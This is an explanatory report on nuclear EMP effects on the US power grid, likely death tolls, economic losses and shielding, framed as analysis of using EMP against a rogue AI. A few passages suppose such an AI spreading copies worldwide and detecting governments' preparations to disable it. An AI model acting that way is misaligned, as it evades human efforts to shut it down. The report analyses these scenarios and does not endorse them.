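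EPRI concluded that E1 and E3 together could cause a regional blackout, but not a nationwide one. In its models, E1 alone didn't immediately black out a whole interconnection. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* explains that EPRI called the E1 finding inconclusive because nobody knew how damaged relays would behave in a real event, or how damage to generator controls would affect the grid over a longer period.

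A group at Sandia National Laboratories tried to deal with the uncertainty by simulating many random combinations of failures. In *Modeling Framework for Bulk Electric Grid Impacts from HEMP E1 and E3*, Pierre, Krofcheck and colleagues (2021) use test results to plot a curve showing how likely a device is to fail at each voltage. They calculate the voltage that E1 would deliver to every device in a given scenario, then use the curve to simulate failures at random. A relay with a 20 per cent chance of failing at its voltage fails in about one run out of five.

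The program then simulates the grid with those devices out of action while E3 increases the demand for reactive power. The remaining relays can disconnect more equipment as the voltage changes, and the program records where customers lose power. Researchers run the simulation many times to see how often a large blackout occurs and which failures tend to cause it. Finally, they calculate how much essential demand the surviving grid could serve.

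Pierre and colleagues presented this as a method and warned against reading their results as a forecast. They used invented data on a synthetic grid, an artificial network that resembles a real one. They also called their way of combining E1 and E3 highly conservative, because the same burst doesn't maximise both and the areas of greatest effect may overlap only slightly. Adding the worst published E1 damage to the worst published E3 damage may therefore give a total that no single explosion could cause.

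Work on a more realistic version was still under way in 2024. *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024) describes software that Sandia, Los Alamos, Texas A&M and the Western Area Power Administration, a federal electricity supplier, were building to simulate both parts of the pulse on a large grid. Despite two decades of reports, it acknowledges that the vulnerability of the American grid to HEMP "is not well known".

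### EPRI's critics and its replies

The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force criticized the scope of EPRI's study as well as its choice of field. EPRI had studied only the transmission system, leaving out power stations, local distribution networks and much of the communications equipment that operators depend on. It had considered only one burst at a time and said little about how companies would find, program and install replacement relays if fuel, vehicles and staff were all scarce. The task force thought these gaps made it premature to dismiss a blackout lasting months or years.

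Its comparison with the blackout of August 2003 is particularly effective. That failure began with overgrown trees touching power lines, and it cut off more than 70,000 megawatts of demand and about 50 million people. In EPRI's combined study, a HEMP attack disconnected 27,870 megawatts in the same Eastern Interconnection, about 40 per cent as much. It seems odd that a pulse which disturbs equipment at thousands of places would disconnect less than a failure that began with a few trees. In one case of EPRI's own 2017 voltage simulation, which used a weaker E3 field, about 60,300 megawatts of demand had already been lost when the simulation broke down.

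How far a cascade spreads depends on how heavily loaded the lines are and which ones fail first, so a small fault in one place can spread further than a larger one elsewhere. The 2003 blackout therefore doesn't prove that every large disturbance will spread as far. The comparison is better evidence that EPRI's figure is uncertain than that it is too low.

The task force also argued that damaged relays could leave transformers connected while E3 currents flowed through them. EPRI's heating calculations partly cover this case, because they assume that the grid stays up and the current flows throughout the event, though a voltage collapse would probably interrupt the current in many places. But the calculations don't cover ordinary electrical faults that a damaged relay fails to clear, which can destroy a transformer much faster than the heating EPRI studied.

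Some members of the task force suspected a conflict of interest because electricity companies fund EPRI. They accused it of supplying respectable scientific reasons for the industry's preferred policies. Sixty-three American utilities took part in the project, and they would have to pay for much of the protection. Their financial interest is a good reason to want EPRI's data published, but it isn't evidence of an error. EPRI's finding that E3 alone could black out several states also runs against any interest the utilities had in avoiding that expense.

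EPRI doesn't appear to have published a point-by-point reply. Horton had defended EPRI's main conclusion before the task force's review appeared. He told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that some reports predicted a blackout of many months or a year, but "our research and what we did didn't show that". In EPRI Journal he said that the effects on the transmission system were real and of concern, and that companies could reduce them.

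EPRI largely conceded the criticism of its scope and planned further work on power stations and other infrastructure. It later found that E1 could also cause widespread damage or disruption in local distribution networks, including their insulation. That finding was preliminary, but it supports the critics. Customers can still lose power when every transmission line is working, and distribution networks have far more equipment for crews to inspect than transmission networks do.

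### The Quebec blackout of March 1989

Solar storms are the only events similar to E3 that have affected a modern grid. The Sun throws out a cloud of charged gas, which disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives slowly changing currents through long power lines. On 13 March 1989, such a storm blacked out the grid run by Hydro-Québec, the electricity company of the Canadian province of Quebec. About six million people lost power, most of them for around nine hours.

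According to EPRI, the root causes of the Quebec blackout were the extra reactive power that saturated transformers drew and the harmonics they produced. The blackout confirms the central step in the models, that slow currents can bring down a large grid without destroying it first. It also shows a weakness in EPRI's 2017 simulation, which included the reactive power but left out the harmonics.

The 1989 storm was not the strongest on record. Rivera and colleagues list its strength as −589 nanoteslas on an index that measures how far a storm weakens the magnetic field near the equator. They give −900 for a storm in May 1921 and −1,200 for the Carrington storm of 1859, long before modern power grids. The index can't be converted directly into volts per kilometre at a particular place, which also depend on latitude, the rock below and how quickly the field changes.

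Horton says E3 can be much stronger than a solar storm but lasts only a few minutes, while a severe storm can go on for days. The stronger field makes a voltage collapse more likely, but the shorter duration gives transformers less time to overheat. In its 2022 study, EPRI calculated that the early stage of E3, which lasts about 12 seconds, would not push a transformer past its temperature limits even with a current of 5,000 amperes.

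A solar storm has no E1 because it lacks the sudden, intense flash of gamma rays that starts E1 in a nuclear explosion. The Sun does give off bursts of high-energy radiation, but they last far too long to set the electrons in the upper atmosphere moving all at once. Humphreys (2022) explains in *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats* that storms are comparable only to the late part of the pulse, and even then they differ from it in rise time, duration, strength and area.

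This makes Quebec's quick recovery less reassuring. The operators still had working relays, computers and telephones, and HEMP could have damaged some of each. *Grid Security* (2019), from the Edison Electric Institute, the American electricity companies' trade association, also warns against treating E3 and solar storms as the same thing, partly because measures against one could interfere with protection against the other.

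EPRI assumes that grid operators would have no warning of an attack, but a government using HEMP against an AI could warn its own operators and let them prepare. The AI might notice the preparations, however.

### How likely a blackout is and how long it might last

A high-altitude burst over the United States that produces a strong E3 would more likely than not cause a regional blackout. EPRI assumed a fairly low E3 field and no damage to electronics, and still found a collapse in five of its 11 cases and a possible smaller one in two more. Damage to relays and controls would add to the risk, as would harmonics. A single burst is unlikely to black out the whole country. A campaign against an AI with copies on every continent would need many bursts, but none of the EPRI studies considered several at once.

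The prediction is weaker for bursts that produce little E3. Rivera and colleagues note that some high-altitude explosions would create a considerable E1 pulse without much E3, and Vermeer's strategy against AI relies on E1. With little E3, a blackout would depend on how many relays and controls failed, and EPRI calls its own results on those failures inconclusive.

Nobody can predict with similar confidence how long the blackout would last. EPRI's voltage simulation stopped after less than two minutes, and the transformer studies counted machines at risk without simulating repairs. If the controls mostly survived, the power might return within hours or a few days, as it did in Quebec. EPRI expected recovery to resemble that from other large outages, but according to Power Magazine, only if companies first installed protection against E1. Its forecast is therefore a poor guide to recovery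 on a grid without that protection.

Restarting a dead grid is difficult even with working electronics. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so operators begin with a few *black-start* units, which can start on their own, and use them to supply other stations through selected lines and substations. They must balance generation and demand as they reconnect each area. EPRI recommended protecting the control centres, black-start units and substations on these routes, because the work would be much slower without communications and remote control. Technicians might have to visit sites one at a time to reset or replace relays, which could extend the outage to weeks.

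Loss of large transformers could make the blackout longer still in some places. Humphreys says they take a long time to manufacture, customise and transport. The EMP Commission's figure of up to a year for some critical grid components dates from 2008 and describes ordinary orders. The wait could be longer after a pulse, because many companies would want replacements at once and some factories might be in the blackout. Companies with suitable spares could recover much sooner, and a grid can often route power around a missing transformer at reduced capacity.

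EPRI estimates a few dozen failures at most, which would leave some areas short of power for months while most of the region recovered. If there were hundreds of failures, as the pessimists fear, much of the region could be blacked out for months. The evidence favours the lower number for a single burst, but most of it comes from one organisation, which modelled a grid from 2016 and 2017. Companies have since added large amounts of solar and wind power and battery storage, which all connect to the grid through electronics. Humphreys reports that these could make the grid more resilient or more vulnerable, and that research on how they would withstand HEMP is still at an early stage.

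## Estimates of deaths, economic loss and recovery time

HEMP does not injure people directly, so any deaths would come from its consequences, such as plane crashes, ventilators losing power, contaminated water or hunger. The death toll would depend largely on how much of a country lost electricity and for how long, and the grid models' estimates of both are very uncertain.

The EMP Commission's 2008 report describes the likely sequence of effects on food, water, transport and emergency services. These chapters contain few calculations. The commission mostly looked at what happened after hurricanes and ice storms, then argued that HEMP would be worse because it would cover a larger area and damage electronics as well as cutting the power.

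### The first day

People aboard airliners would be the largest group in immediate danger. When the EMP Commission reported, more than 6,000 airliners carrying about 300,000 people were in American airspace at the busiest time of an average day. Boeing protects its aircraft against lightning, and some of their flight controls have up to four redundant channels. However, Boeing's lightning tests used frequencies of 1 and 10 megahertz, while other aircraft responded to HEMP mostly between 10 and 100 megahertz in tests. The commission could not rule out crashes.

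Air traffic control might fail at the same time, because its centres rely on computer networks like those that malfunctioned in tests. Pilots could still land by sight in clear weather, but landing at night or in fog would be much harder. At the worst moment, 300,000 passengers and crew would be exposed, but the commission did not estimate how many would die.

Most road vehicles would probably still run, but faulty traffic lights and a few stalled cars could block the roads. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, more than 5,000 traffic lights failed in South Florida, and the jams kept deliveries from reaching supermarkets that had survived the storm. Rescuers would also have to reach people trapped in lifts and underground trains.

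Americans made more than 200 million emergency calls a year at the time of the report. After a pulse they would make far more, while some of the telephone exchanges, radios and dispatch computers that handle them would not be working. Sparks from electrical equipment might start fires, and people using candles would start others. The commission knew of no reliable way to predict the number of fires, but even a few at once could be too many for a local fire department.

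### The first week

Water would probably become urgent before food. A person can die in three or four days without water, and shops typically stock enough drinks for one to three days of normal demand. Some water systems have emergency generators that could maintain a reduced supply for a short time. The largest treatment plants can use about 100 megawatts, which the EMP Commission considered too much for backup generators to supply.

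Montreal came close to this situation during the ice storm of January 1998. The two treatment plants serving 1.5 million people lost power, leaving the area with only four to eight hours of water. Officials kept the shortage secret to prevent hoarding, but people noticed their taps running dry and emptied the shops of bottled water. The authorities told residents to boil their water, which many could not do without electricity. The fire department prepared to use a demolition crane to knock down buildings next to a fire so that it would not spread. Provincial officials considered evacuating the city, but the electricity company restored power to the plants first.

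Many people could still get water from a river or lake, so disease might kill more of them than thirst. Sewage works also need electricity, so in a long blackout people could be drinking from rivers that receive their untreated sewage. When Hurricane Floyd cut the power in 1999, three pumps stopped at a sewage plant in Baltimore and 24 million gallons of waste ran into the city's waterways.

Some patients would be in danger sooner than everyone else. People who use oxygen concentrators or respirators at home and have no backup would need another source of power or oxygen within hours. People on dialysis would be at risk after several days without electricity, and later so would anyone whose medicine had run out. Many of these patients would have to go to hospitals, which would be relying on generators and fuel deliveries. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, generators for emergency communications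 ran out of fuel or broke down from overuse.

City supermarkets carry enough food for one to three days, but many households have enough at home for several days or even weeks, so not everyone would be hungry by the fourth day. When a snowstorm stopped deliveries around Washington for about a week in 1996, people lived on what they had at home. The poorest households would have the least food stored. At the time of the report, 33.6 million Americans, almost 12 per cent of the population, lived in households that could not be sure of affording enough food.

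Regional warehouses supply the supermarkets and usually hold about a month's food for several counties. A blackout would spoil much of the fresh and frozen food, and some refrigerators the commission tested failed at low to moderate pulse levels. Tins and dry goods would last, but lorries would have to collect them and shops would have to hand them out. After Hurricane Lili in 2002, thirty supermarkets in south Louisiana stayed closed because their tills had no power. Nobody died of hunger or thirst in that blackout, because the area was small and help soon arrived from outside.

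### The following months

According to the EMP Commission, a person with no food has trouble with simple mental tasks after four or five days, is almost incapacitated after two weeks, and typically dies after one or two months. Since most people would begin with some food at home and might get more from warehouses, healthy adults would be unlikely to starve to death in large numbers before the second month. Well before then, many would be too weak to work, including the people trying to repair the grid.

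Over a longer period, farms would run short of fuel, fertiliser, pesticides and pumped irrigation water. American farming has very few people to do the work of its machines. In 1900 about 30 million of the country's 76 million people lived on farms, so each farm resident fed roughly two and a half people. By 2008 about 4.5 million of 300 million did, so each fed about 67. The area under cultivation grew by only 6 per cent over the same period.

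Yet the country also had large stores of food. The commission cites private grain stocks of more than 255 million tonnes, or about 850 kilograms for each of 300 million people. A kilogram of dry grain provides roughly 3,400 kilocalories, so a person eating nothing else would need about 225 kilograms a year. In theory, the grain could have fed the whole population for more than three years.

In practice the grain would feed far fewer people. Stocks rise after the harvest and fall before the next one, and farmers grow much of the grain for animals. It is also far from most cities, and people would have to load, move, mill and cook it. But the calculation suggests that hunger in the first year would come mainly from a breakdown in transport and processing, and less from a bad harvest. The commission made a similar comparison with recent famines in poor countries, where relief existed but could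 not reach the people who needed it.

Imports would slow but might not stop. Most of the dockside cranes the commission examined in Virginia, and all those at one of Baltimore's two terminals, ran on mains electricity with no backup. Ten cranes at the other Baltimore terminal had diesel engines. Terminals typically held enough diesel for 10 to 20 days, and their staff could rebuild lost container records in a few days by walking round the yard.

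A shortage of spare parts could delay the rest of the recovery. After Hurricane Andrew, which devastated only 165 square miles, repair crews brought transformers to Florida from other states, leaving the whole country short of them for a year. Foreign suppliers needed six months to build replacements. The commission expected restoring air traffic control to take from days to more than a month, partly because the aviation authority lacked the staff and spares for mass repairs. Companies that normally borrow repair crews from their neighbours would be unable to, because those crews would be busy at home.

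### Where the figure of 90 per cent came from

The best-known estimate, that up to 90 per cent of Americans would die within a year, goes back to a brief exchange about a novel at a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 10 July 2008. The transcript was published as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009).

Roscoe Bartlett, a Maryland congressman who had campaigned on the subject for years, told the hearing about the novel *One Second After*. In it, a nuclear explosion high above Nebraska shuts down the entire country's infrastructure. A year later, 90 per cent of the population is dead, and only 25,000 people are still alive in New York City. Bartlett said he understood this to be a realistic picture of what a very strong attack could do.

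William Graham, the EMP Commission's chairman, replied that the commission thought it was "in the correct range". He added that nobody had experienced the loss of infrastructure in a country of 300 million people. He thought that probably about 30 million of them, or ten per cent, could survive in "a basically rural economy". He cited no model of food production, disease or repair times.

The idea that the population would shrink after a pulse is older than the numerical estimate of deaths. In *Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse*, a speech to the House, Bartlett (2005) recalled an earlier conversation with the physicist Lowell Wood, who later served on the EMP Commission. Wood had compared the pulse to a time machine that would return the country to the technology of a century earlier. When Bartlett objected that such technology could not support the present population, Wood, by Bartlett's account,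 answered, "The population will shrink until it can be supported by the technology."

That conversation probably took place on 1 June 1999, when Bartlett chaired a hearing at which Wood testified (U.S. House of Representatives, 1999). The Heritage Foundation's *The Electromagnetic Pulse Commission Warns of an Old Threat* also reports Wood's comparison with the technology of a century ago. The opening remarks at a U.S. Senate hearing in March 2005 described the likely death toll only as "almost unthinkable".

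After 2008 the figure spread without some of its original conditions. In *Electromagnetic Pulse* (2014), Peter Pry, who had worked on the EMP Commission's staff, told a House subcommittee that either a nuclear pulse or a great solar storm could "kill 9 of 10 Americans through starvation, disease, and societal collapse". Bartlett's question to Graham had concerned an extremely strong nuclear attack, but Pry also applied the figure to a solar storm, which produces no E1. He also said that the 1989 storm had "destroyed" Quebec's grid, although most customers there had power again the same day.

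Pry gave the 90 per cent figure in his opening summary without deriving it. It would mean 279 million deaths in the population of 310 million he mentioned. Later in his testimony, he cited several studies as concluding that "millions could die" in a great solar storm. Even 1 per cent of the population would be about 3 million people, which also fits "millions", so those studies don't specifically support 90 per cent.

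Power Magazine quotes James Woolsey, a former CIA director, telling Congress that one estimate was that two-thirds of the population would die within a year or so, and another was 90 per cent. He doesn't say in the quoted remarks who made either estimate.

### Testing the arithmetic

Graham's reasoning amounts to a simple formula:

D = 1 − K/P

where D is the share of people who die, P is the population before the pulse and K is the number the country could support afterwards. If P is 300 million and K is 30 million, D is 90 per cent. Everything depends on K, and Graham gave no source for his figure.

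The commission's own figures suggest a higher value for K. The United States supported 76 million people in 1900 on slightly less farmland, when few farms had electricity or tractors. Using 76 million for K gives a death rate of about 75 per cent. Graham's figure of 30 million equals the number of people who lived on farms in 1900, but those people also fed another 46 million. Woolsey's estimate that two-thirds would die implies about 100 million survivors.

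None of these results is a forecast. The farmers of 1900 had millions of working horses, suitable tools and the skill to use them, so K could be lower than 76 million today. It could also be much higher, because modern farmers have better seed, and some fuel, machinery and electricity would remain. The formula assumes that the whole country loses its technology permanently, so it estimates the population that might eventually remain, not the number of people who would die in the first year, when survivors could still eat stored grain and engineers would be restoring power.

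Graham's other answers at the hearing also went beyond his evidence. Bartlett said that after a pulse that might reach 200 kV/m, only people whose cars had old-fashioned ignition systems could drive. Graham told the House Armed Services Committee that all the data the commission had obtained supported this description. But the commission had tested cars only up to about a quarter of that field strength, and few had stalled.

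The EMP Commission was more careful in its written report. The preface warns that if much of the grid failed for a substantial period, "many people may ultimately die" for lack of the basic necessities of life, but it gives no percentage.

### The critics' case

The 90 per cent figure for deaths depends on several severe failures happening together. The blackout would have to cover nearly the whole country and last for many months. Warehouses, grain stores and imports would have to supply very little food, and the government would have to fail to move people to places that still had supplies. Critics such as the nuclear weapons analyst Joe Cirincione have also accused campaigners of trying to frighten Americans into policies that a rational analysis would not support. This is a weaker argument against the figure because, even if it were true of some campaigners, it wouldn't show that the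 death toll would be low.

The grid studies make the first of these conditions doubtful for a single burst, since EPRI's simulations produced regional blackouts but no national one. Storms provide some evidence on the others. After Katrina, New Orleans and the nearby coast had no power for weeks, and some places had none for months, but people could leave. In all the storms the EMP Commission examined for their effect on water supplies, emergency deliveries prevented deaths from dehydration.

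The commission replied that storms "grossly understate" the danger. After a hurricane, undamaged towns nearby send food, water, generators and repair crews. In a larger disaster, more people need help and fewer can give it. The commission judged that Katrina affected food and water about as much as a *small* HEMP attack would. At the time, the government's plan for food shortages assumed that schools and other institutions on the edge of a disaster area could feed up to 10,000 people for three days.

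Both arguments are reasonable, but for different events. The storms are a fair guide to a regional blackout that lasts days or a few weeks, but a poor guide to one across half a continent, because no storm has cut off outside help on that scale.

### Estimates of economic loss

The economic estimates have a stated method, which makes them easier to check. The Congressional Research Service summarises a study published in September 2007 by Sage Policy Group, a Baltimore consultancy, and Instant Access Networks, which sells computer rooms shielded against HEMP. The two firms considered a burst affecting everything within at least 500 miles, but calculated losses only for the region around Baltimore, Washington and Richmond, which they thought would suffer about a tenth of the total.

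They first assumed what share of each kind of equipment the pulse would damage and how long it would take to replace. The months below are the midpoints of the firms' ranges.

| Equipment | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid transformers | 10%, 2.5 months | 40%, 13.5 months | 70%, 33 months |
| Other grid equipment | 30%, 1.5 months | 40%, 5 months | 50%, 10 months |
| Large communications systems | 10%, 4 months | 20%, 18 months | 50%, 27 months |
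| Small communications systems | 5%, 2 months | 20%, 12 months | 50%, 17 months |
| SCADA | 5%, 1.5 months | 20%, 5 months | 50%, 10 months |
| Large electronics | 20%, 4 months | 45%, 12 months | 70%, 17 months |
| Small electronics | 1%, 1.5 months | 2%, 5 months | 3%, 10 months |

The firms calculated how much the economy could still produce by multiplying the remaining capacity of the grid by that of the communications systems. In the high case each kept half its capacity, so the economy could run at a quarter of its normal level (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). Output would then recover as companies replaced the equipment, slowly at first and faster once basic services were working.

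In the worst case, the region would lose more than $770 billion of output and parts of its infrastructure would be out of order for years. In the most favourable case, recovery would take one month and cost $34 billion, or $9 billion if critical infrastructure had shielding. The highest figure is about 85 times the lowest. If the region suffered a tenth of the total damage, the total without shielding would be between $340 billion and $7.7 trillion, the latter being more than half of US GDP in 2007.

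The firms described the $770 billion as 7 per cent of annual gross domestic product (GDP), which implies a GDP of about $11 trillion. The actual figure for 2007 was about $14 trillion. The firms may have used inflation-adjusted figures.

The multiplication is a bigger weakness, because it is correct only if power failures and communications failures are unrelated. By the study's logic, the region could still produce half its normal output if the same half lost both services, but would produce nothing if one half lost power and the other lost communications. Telephone and data networks need electricity, so the failures would probably overlap, and the study may exaggerate the loss. It may understate the loss in other ways, because a factory with power and telephones still can't work without water, staff or deliveries.

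Later research casts doubt on the study's assumption about transformers. In EPRI's most pessimistic calculation, one burst put only 49 large transformers across the whole grid at risk of overheating. The study's low case has 10 per cent of the region's transformer capacity damaged. One region could have more than its share of the failures, and E1 might damage some transformers in other ways, but the study's higher figures of 40 and 70 per cent look very high for a single burst.

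Instant Access Networks also had an interest in the result, since a large difference between shielded and unshielded losses would help to sell its product. The firms said their assumptions were within limits that a broad range of experts accepted, but those limits included damage rates of both 10 and 70 per cent, so the experts had ruled out little. The study is useful for showing how quickly losses grow with repair time, but its dollar figures are based on the economy of almost twenty years ago.

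### Why there is no defensible single death toll

Estimating a death toll would require at least four numbers that nobody has measured: how much equipment would fail, how long repairs would take, how much food and clean water could still reach people, and how many people could move elsewhere. An error in one would affect the others. If fuel deliveries stopped, for example, repairs would slow and hospitals would lose power.

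Past storms suggest that if a region lost power for a few days, most deaths would come from accidents, fires and failed medical equipment, and few healthy people would die of thirst or hunger. A blackout lasting weeks across several states would put far more patients at risk and make outbreaks of disease likely. If most of the country had no power for most of a year and little help from abroad, millions of deaths would be plausible. Nobody can rule out that 90 per cent of the population would die in that last case, but no calculation shows that this is more likely than a death toll of 10 or 50 per cent.

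Using HEMP against an AI with copies around the world would be closer to the last case than to the storms, because it would need many bursts and leave fewer undamaged places to send help. It could also cause hunger in countries the pulse never reached. The EMP Commission reported that the United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina supplied more than 80 per cent of the world's net cereal exports, and that the United States supplied over half. The estimates from Graham, Pry and Woolsey count only American deaths, so they leave out anyone abroad who would starve if those shipments stopped.

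## Shielding: what it stops, what it costs and who has it

The estimates of deaths and losses mostly assume that the pulse reaches ordinary equipment with little protection. Engineers have known for decades how to protect electronics from E1, and a well-built metal room keeps out nearly all of it. The US military has a standard for such rooms, but most civilian equipment sits in ordinary buildings. A pulse's effect on an AI, or on the people opposing it, therefore depends partly on whose equipment is shielded.

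### How protection works

The basic method is to put the equipment inside a closed metal box, which can be as small as a cabinet or as large as a building. The pulse drives currents across the outside of the box, and these currents cancel most of the field inside. Much of the public guidance comes from *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), developed by the National Coordinating Center for Communications, part of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

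For the strongest protection, CISA recommends steel sheets 3 to 6 millimetres thick on all six sides, including the floor, with welded seams. People enter through a metal vestibule with two doors, only one of which can open at a time. Air comes in through narrow metal tubes, which block radio waves below a certain frequency:

f = 1.5 × 10⁸ / d

Here f is the frequency in hertz and d is the width of the tube in metres. A tube 10 centimetres wide blocks waves below 1.5 gigahertz, a range that includes essentially all of E1. The tube also has to be at least five times as long as it is wide, because the wave weakens gradually as it travels through.

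The metal cables that enter the box are a harder problem. On a power cable, engineers usually combine a surge arrester with a filter. The arrester diverts the current to earth when the voltage rises too high, and the filter blocks the high frequencies of E1 but lets mains power through.

Arresters made for lightning are less effective against E1, since a typical lightning surge takes about a microsecond to build up and an E1 surge takes about a hundredth of that. Even so, CISA thinks cheap ones help. In its example, an arrester on a 120-volt supply starts to work at 240 volts but lets through a peak of 720 volts, three times as high. Commercial equipment normally has to withstand 1,000 volts at its power input in routine interference tests, so it would probably survive.

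Optical fibre avoids the problem for data, but the cable must contain no metal, and any converter outside the shield needs its own protection.

The site also needs its own power, in case the grid fails. Many companies connect their backup generator to the mains through a switch that starts it automatically in a power cut. CISA warns that a surge from the long power lines outside could pass through this connection and destroy the generator's electronics. Very important sites can avoid this by putting an electric motor outside the shield and a generator inside, joined by a shaft that doesn't conduct electricity, so that no power cable crosses the shield.

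A shield needs regular testing after construction because corrosion can open a seam, a door gasket can wear out, and a technician can ruin the shielding by drilling a hole for a new cable.

### Standards and decibels

Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB). The field inside the shield is

E(inside) = E(outside) × 10^(−S/20)

where S is the shielding in decibels. Each additional 20 dB therefore reduces the field tenfold. The table applies the formula to the 50 kV/m benchmark, using CISA's rough values for different buildings.

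| Shielding | Example | Field inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | Wooden building | 50 kV/m |
| 5 dB | Masonry building | 28 kV/m |
| 10 dB | Concrete building without windows | 16 kV/m |
| 20 dB | Metal siding, no windows | 5 kV/m |
| 30 dB | All-metal building without windows | 1.6 kV/m |
| 80 dB | Room built to the US military standard | 0.005 kV/m |

The first part of the military standard, MIL-STD-188-125, covers fixed ground sites that handle urgent communications and command tasks, according to Baker's *MIL-STD-188-125-1, High-Altitude EMP Protection for Fixed Ground-Based Facilities*. It generally requires 80 dB of shielding at frequencies up to 1 gigahertz, and tests to show that the protection works in the finished building. The current edition, the US military's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities Performing Critical, Time-Urgent Missions*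 (2021), sets performance requirements without dictating the design.

The tests on cables are just as strict. Engineers drive a pulse of 5,000 amperes along the outside of some above-ground metal conduits, and no more than a tenth of an ampere may reach the signal wires inside.

CISA's civil guidelines have four levels, based on how long an organisation can afford to be out of action:

| Level | Acceptable outage | Main protection | Own power supply |
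|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Longer than a few hours | Lightning arresters; spare equipment unplugged and wrapped in foil | One week |
| 2 | Hours | Arresters rated for HEMP, fibre or shielded cables, better battery backup | Protected from surges on the grid |
| 3 | Minutes | At least 30 dB of shielding, to international commercial standards | 30 days |
| 4 | Seconds | At least 80 dB of shielding, to military standards | More than 30 days |

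Levels 3 and 4 apply to frequencies up to 10 gigahertz, because CISA also wanted protection against portable microwave weapons. It recommended Level 3 for essential computers and data centres that can't be out of action for more than a few minutes. It expected few civilian organisations to need Level 4, but suggested it for the controls of nuclear power stations, medical life support and some air traffic control.

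### The metal-sided building

Metal siding on a windowless building gives about 20 dB of shielding, so where the pulse is strongest, a field of 50 kV/m outside would be about 5 kV/m inside. In the laboratory tests, computer networks began to malfunction at 4 to 8 kV/m and suffered damage at 8 to 16 kV/m. A network in the building might therefore need a restart but would probably not need replacing. Where the field outside was only 5 kV/m, the field inside would be about 0.5 kV/m, too weak to disturb the networks in those tests.

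The 20 dB figure is a rule of thumb, and real buildings vary. Windows or large ventilation openings can let in much more of the field. CISA's chart of how well building materials block radio waves is for 900 megahertz, which is higher than most of E1.

An unfiltered power cable can undo the benefit of the metal walls. According to CISA, cables inside a building with no shielding might pick up about 20 kV in the worst case, which 20 dB of shielding would reduce to about 2 kV. But the building draws its power from outside, and the worst-case surge on an overhead line is about 300 kV. At a wall socket, this surge could still be as high as 50 kV, or 25 times the voltage from the field that leaks through the walls. The injection tests on desktop computers went no higher than 8 kV.

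The surge can also affect equipment that isn't connected to that cable, because current flowing along a cable or metal pipe inside the building creates a new field that other wiring can pick up. Burying the last stretch of an incoming cable reduces the surge more than tenfold, but the building still needs arresters and filters where the cable enters.

Even without a surge from outside, a long network cable can make 20 dB inadequate. CISA modelled a 100-kiloton burst 400 kilometres above the central United States and calculated where equipment on a 100-foot (30-metre) Ethernet cable would fail:

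| Protection | Share of US area with damage | Share of US area with upset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 15.5% |
| 10 dB | 20.9% | 19.9% |
| 20 dB | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| 30 dB | 0% | 0% |

With 20 dB of shielding, equipment would still suffer damage over almost 50,000 square miles. The simple calculation for the metal-sided building does not show this because it accounts only for field strength, not cable length.

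The model probably overestimates the size of the affected areas. It assumes a peak of 50 kV/m from a burst at 400 kilometres, whereas Vermeer writes that a burst generally has to be below 100 kilometres to produce the highest fields. It also sets the threshold for damage at 10 amperes, while Ethernet equipment in the EMP Commission's tests failed at about 100 amperes, although the two groups may have measured the current differently. The comparison between the rows is more useful, and it suggests that even modest protection prevents most of the damage.

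### What protection costs

CISA estimates that Level 3 protection would cost far less than 1 per cent of the total system cost at many sites. It puts the most expensive Level 4 protection at 1 to 5 per cent of the cost of a new system if designers include it from the start. It doesn't give a matching percentage for existing buildings, where workers may have to move equipment, reroute cables and fit steel around what is already there.

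The people behind these figures knew the subject well but had a stake in it. George Baker led the Defense Department programme that developed the military standards, and later advised the EMP Commission. William Radasky, one of the engineers who wrote the 2010 study of E1, founded Metatech, whose staff built the software used for many of the assessments. Metatech's business includes analysing electromagnetic threats, so it could benefit if more organisations wanted protection. An appendix to the guidelines lists companies that sell shielding, with a statement that the government doesn't endorse them.

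The most detailed costs are CISA's estimates for an emergency radio station, which assume that the station already has good lightning protection and a building that provides 10 dB of shielding. Level 1 then costs nothing extra, and Level 2 costs $630, nearly all of it for two better surge protectors and a battery backup. Level 3 costs more than $7,000, of which $6,000 is for a shielded enclosure. At some stations, about $40 of shielded cables could replace the enclosure. These prices leave out maintenance and some labour, and a radio station is a very small site.

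A substation's controls and relays sit in a small building called a control house. According to CISA, the electricity company CenterPoint Energy expected a new shielded control house to cost more than $1 million. It had developed a smaller shielded module for less than 10 per cent of that price. The module holds a backup set of controls, while the original controls stay in use without a shield.

This early estimate came from the company that designed the module, before it had finished field-testing the idea. At these prices, 1,000 modules would cost less than $100 million, while 1,000 new control houses would cost more than $1 billion. Neither figure includes transformers, power stations or the local lines that supply customers. A protected backup would also be useful after a fire or flood.

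Idaho National Laboratory concluded that protecting everything on the grid was impractical because there is so much equipment and it is so widely spread. Like EPRI, it recommended protecting the parts that operators need to restore power. It also warned that most of the available advice didn't cover all three parts of the pulse, so a company could pay for protection against one part and remain exposed to another.

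Another objection, besides cost, is that some protective equipment might make the grid less reliable in normal operation. Electricity companies raised this with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and GAO reported it in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2016). If a new device disconnects a healthy power line by mistake, customers lose power without any pulse, so a company might reasonably want years of trials before installing thousands of such devices.

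### Who has protection now

Military command sites are the best protected. CISA reports that the United States successfully shielded its main military communications network and its strategic missile systems. Shields deteriorate, though, and test results are rarely public, so it's unclear whether every site still meets the shielding standard.

Some emergency broadcasters also have protection. *EMP Mitigation Best Practices*, a Department of Homeland Security guide, shows shielded shelters in Massachusetts from a Federal Emergency Management Agency programme. One type has backup broadcasting equipment, living quarters and food for the staff. After a pulse, the government could use stations like these to tell people where to find water, and anyone with a working battery radio could listen.

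Protection among electricity companies is patchy. In 2016, Idaho National Laboratory found that few had thought much about the subject and that many considered it the military's job. Some had protected their control centres, but without knowing what strength of pulse to prepare for. EPRI's later research gave them better information, though it doesn't show how many have acted on it.

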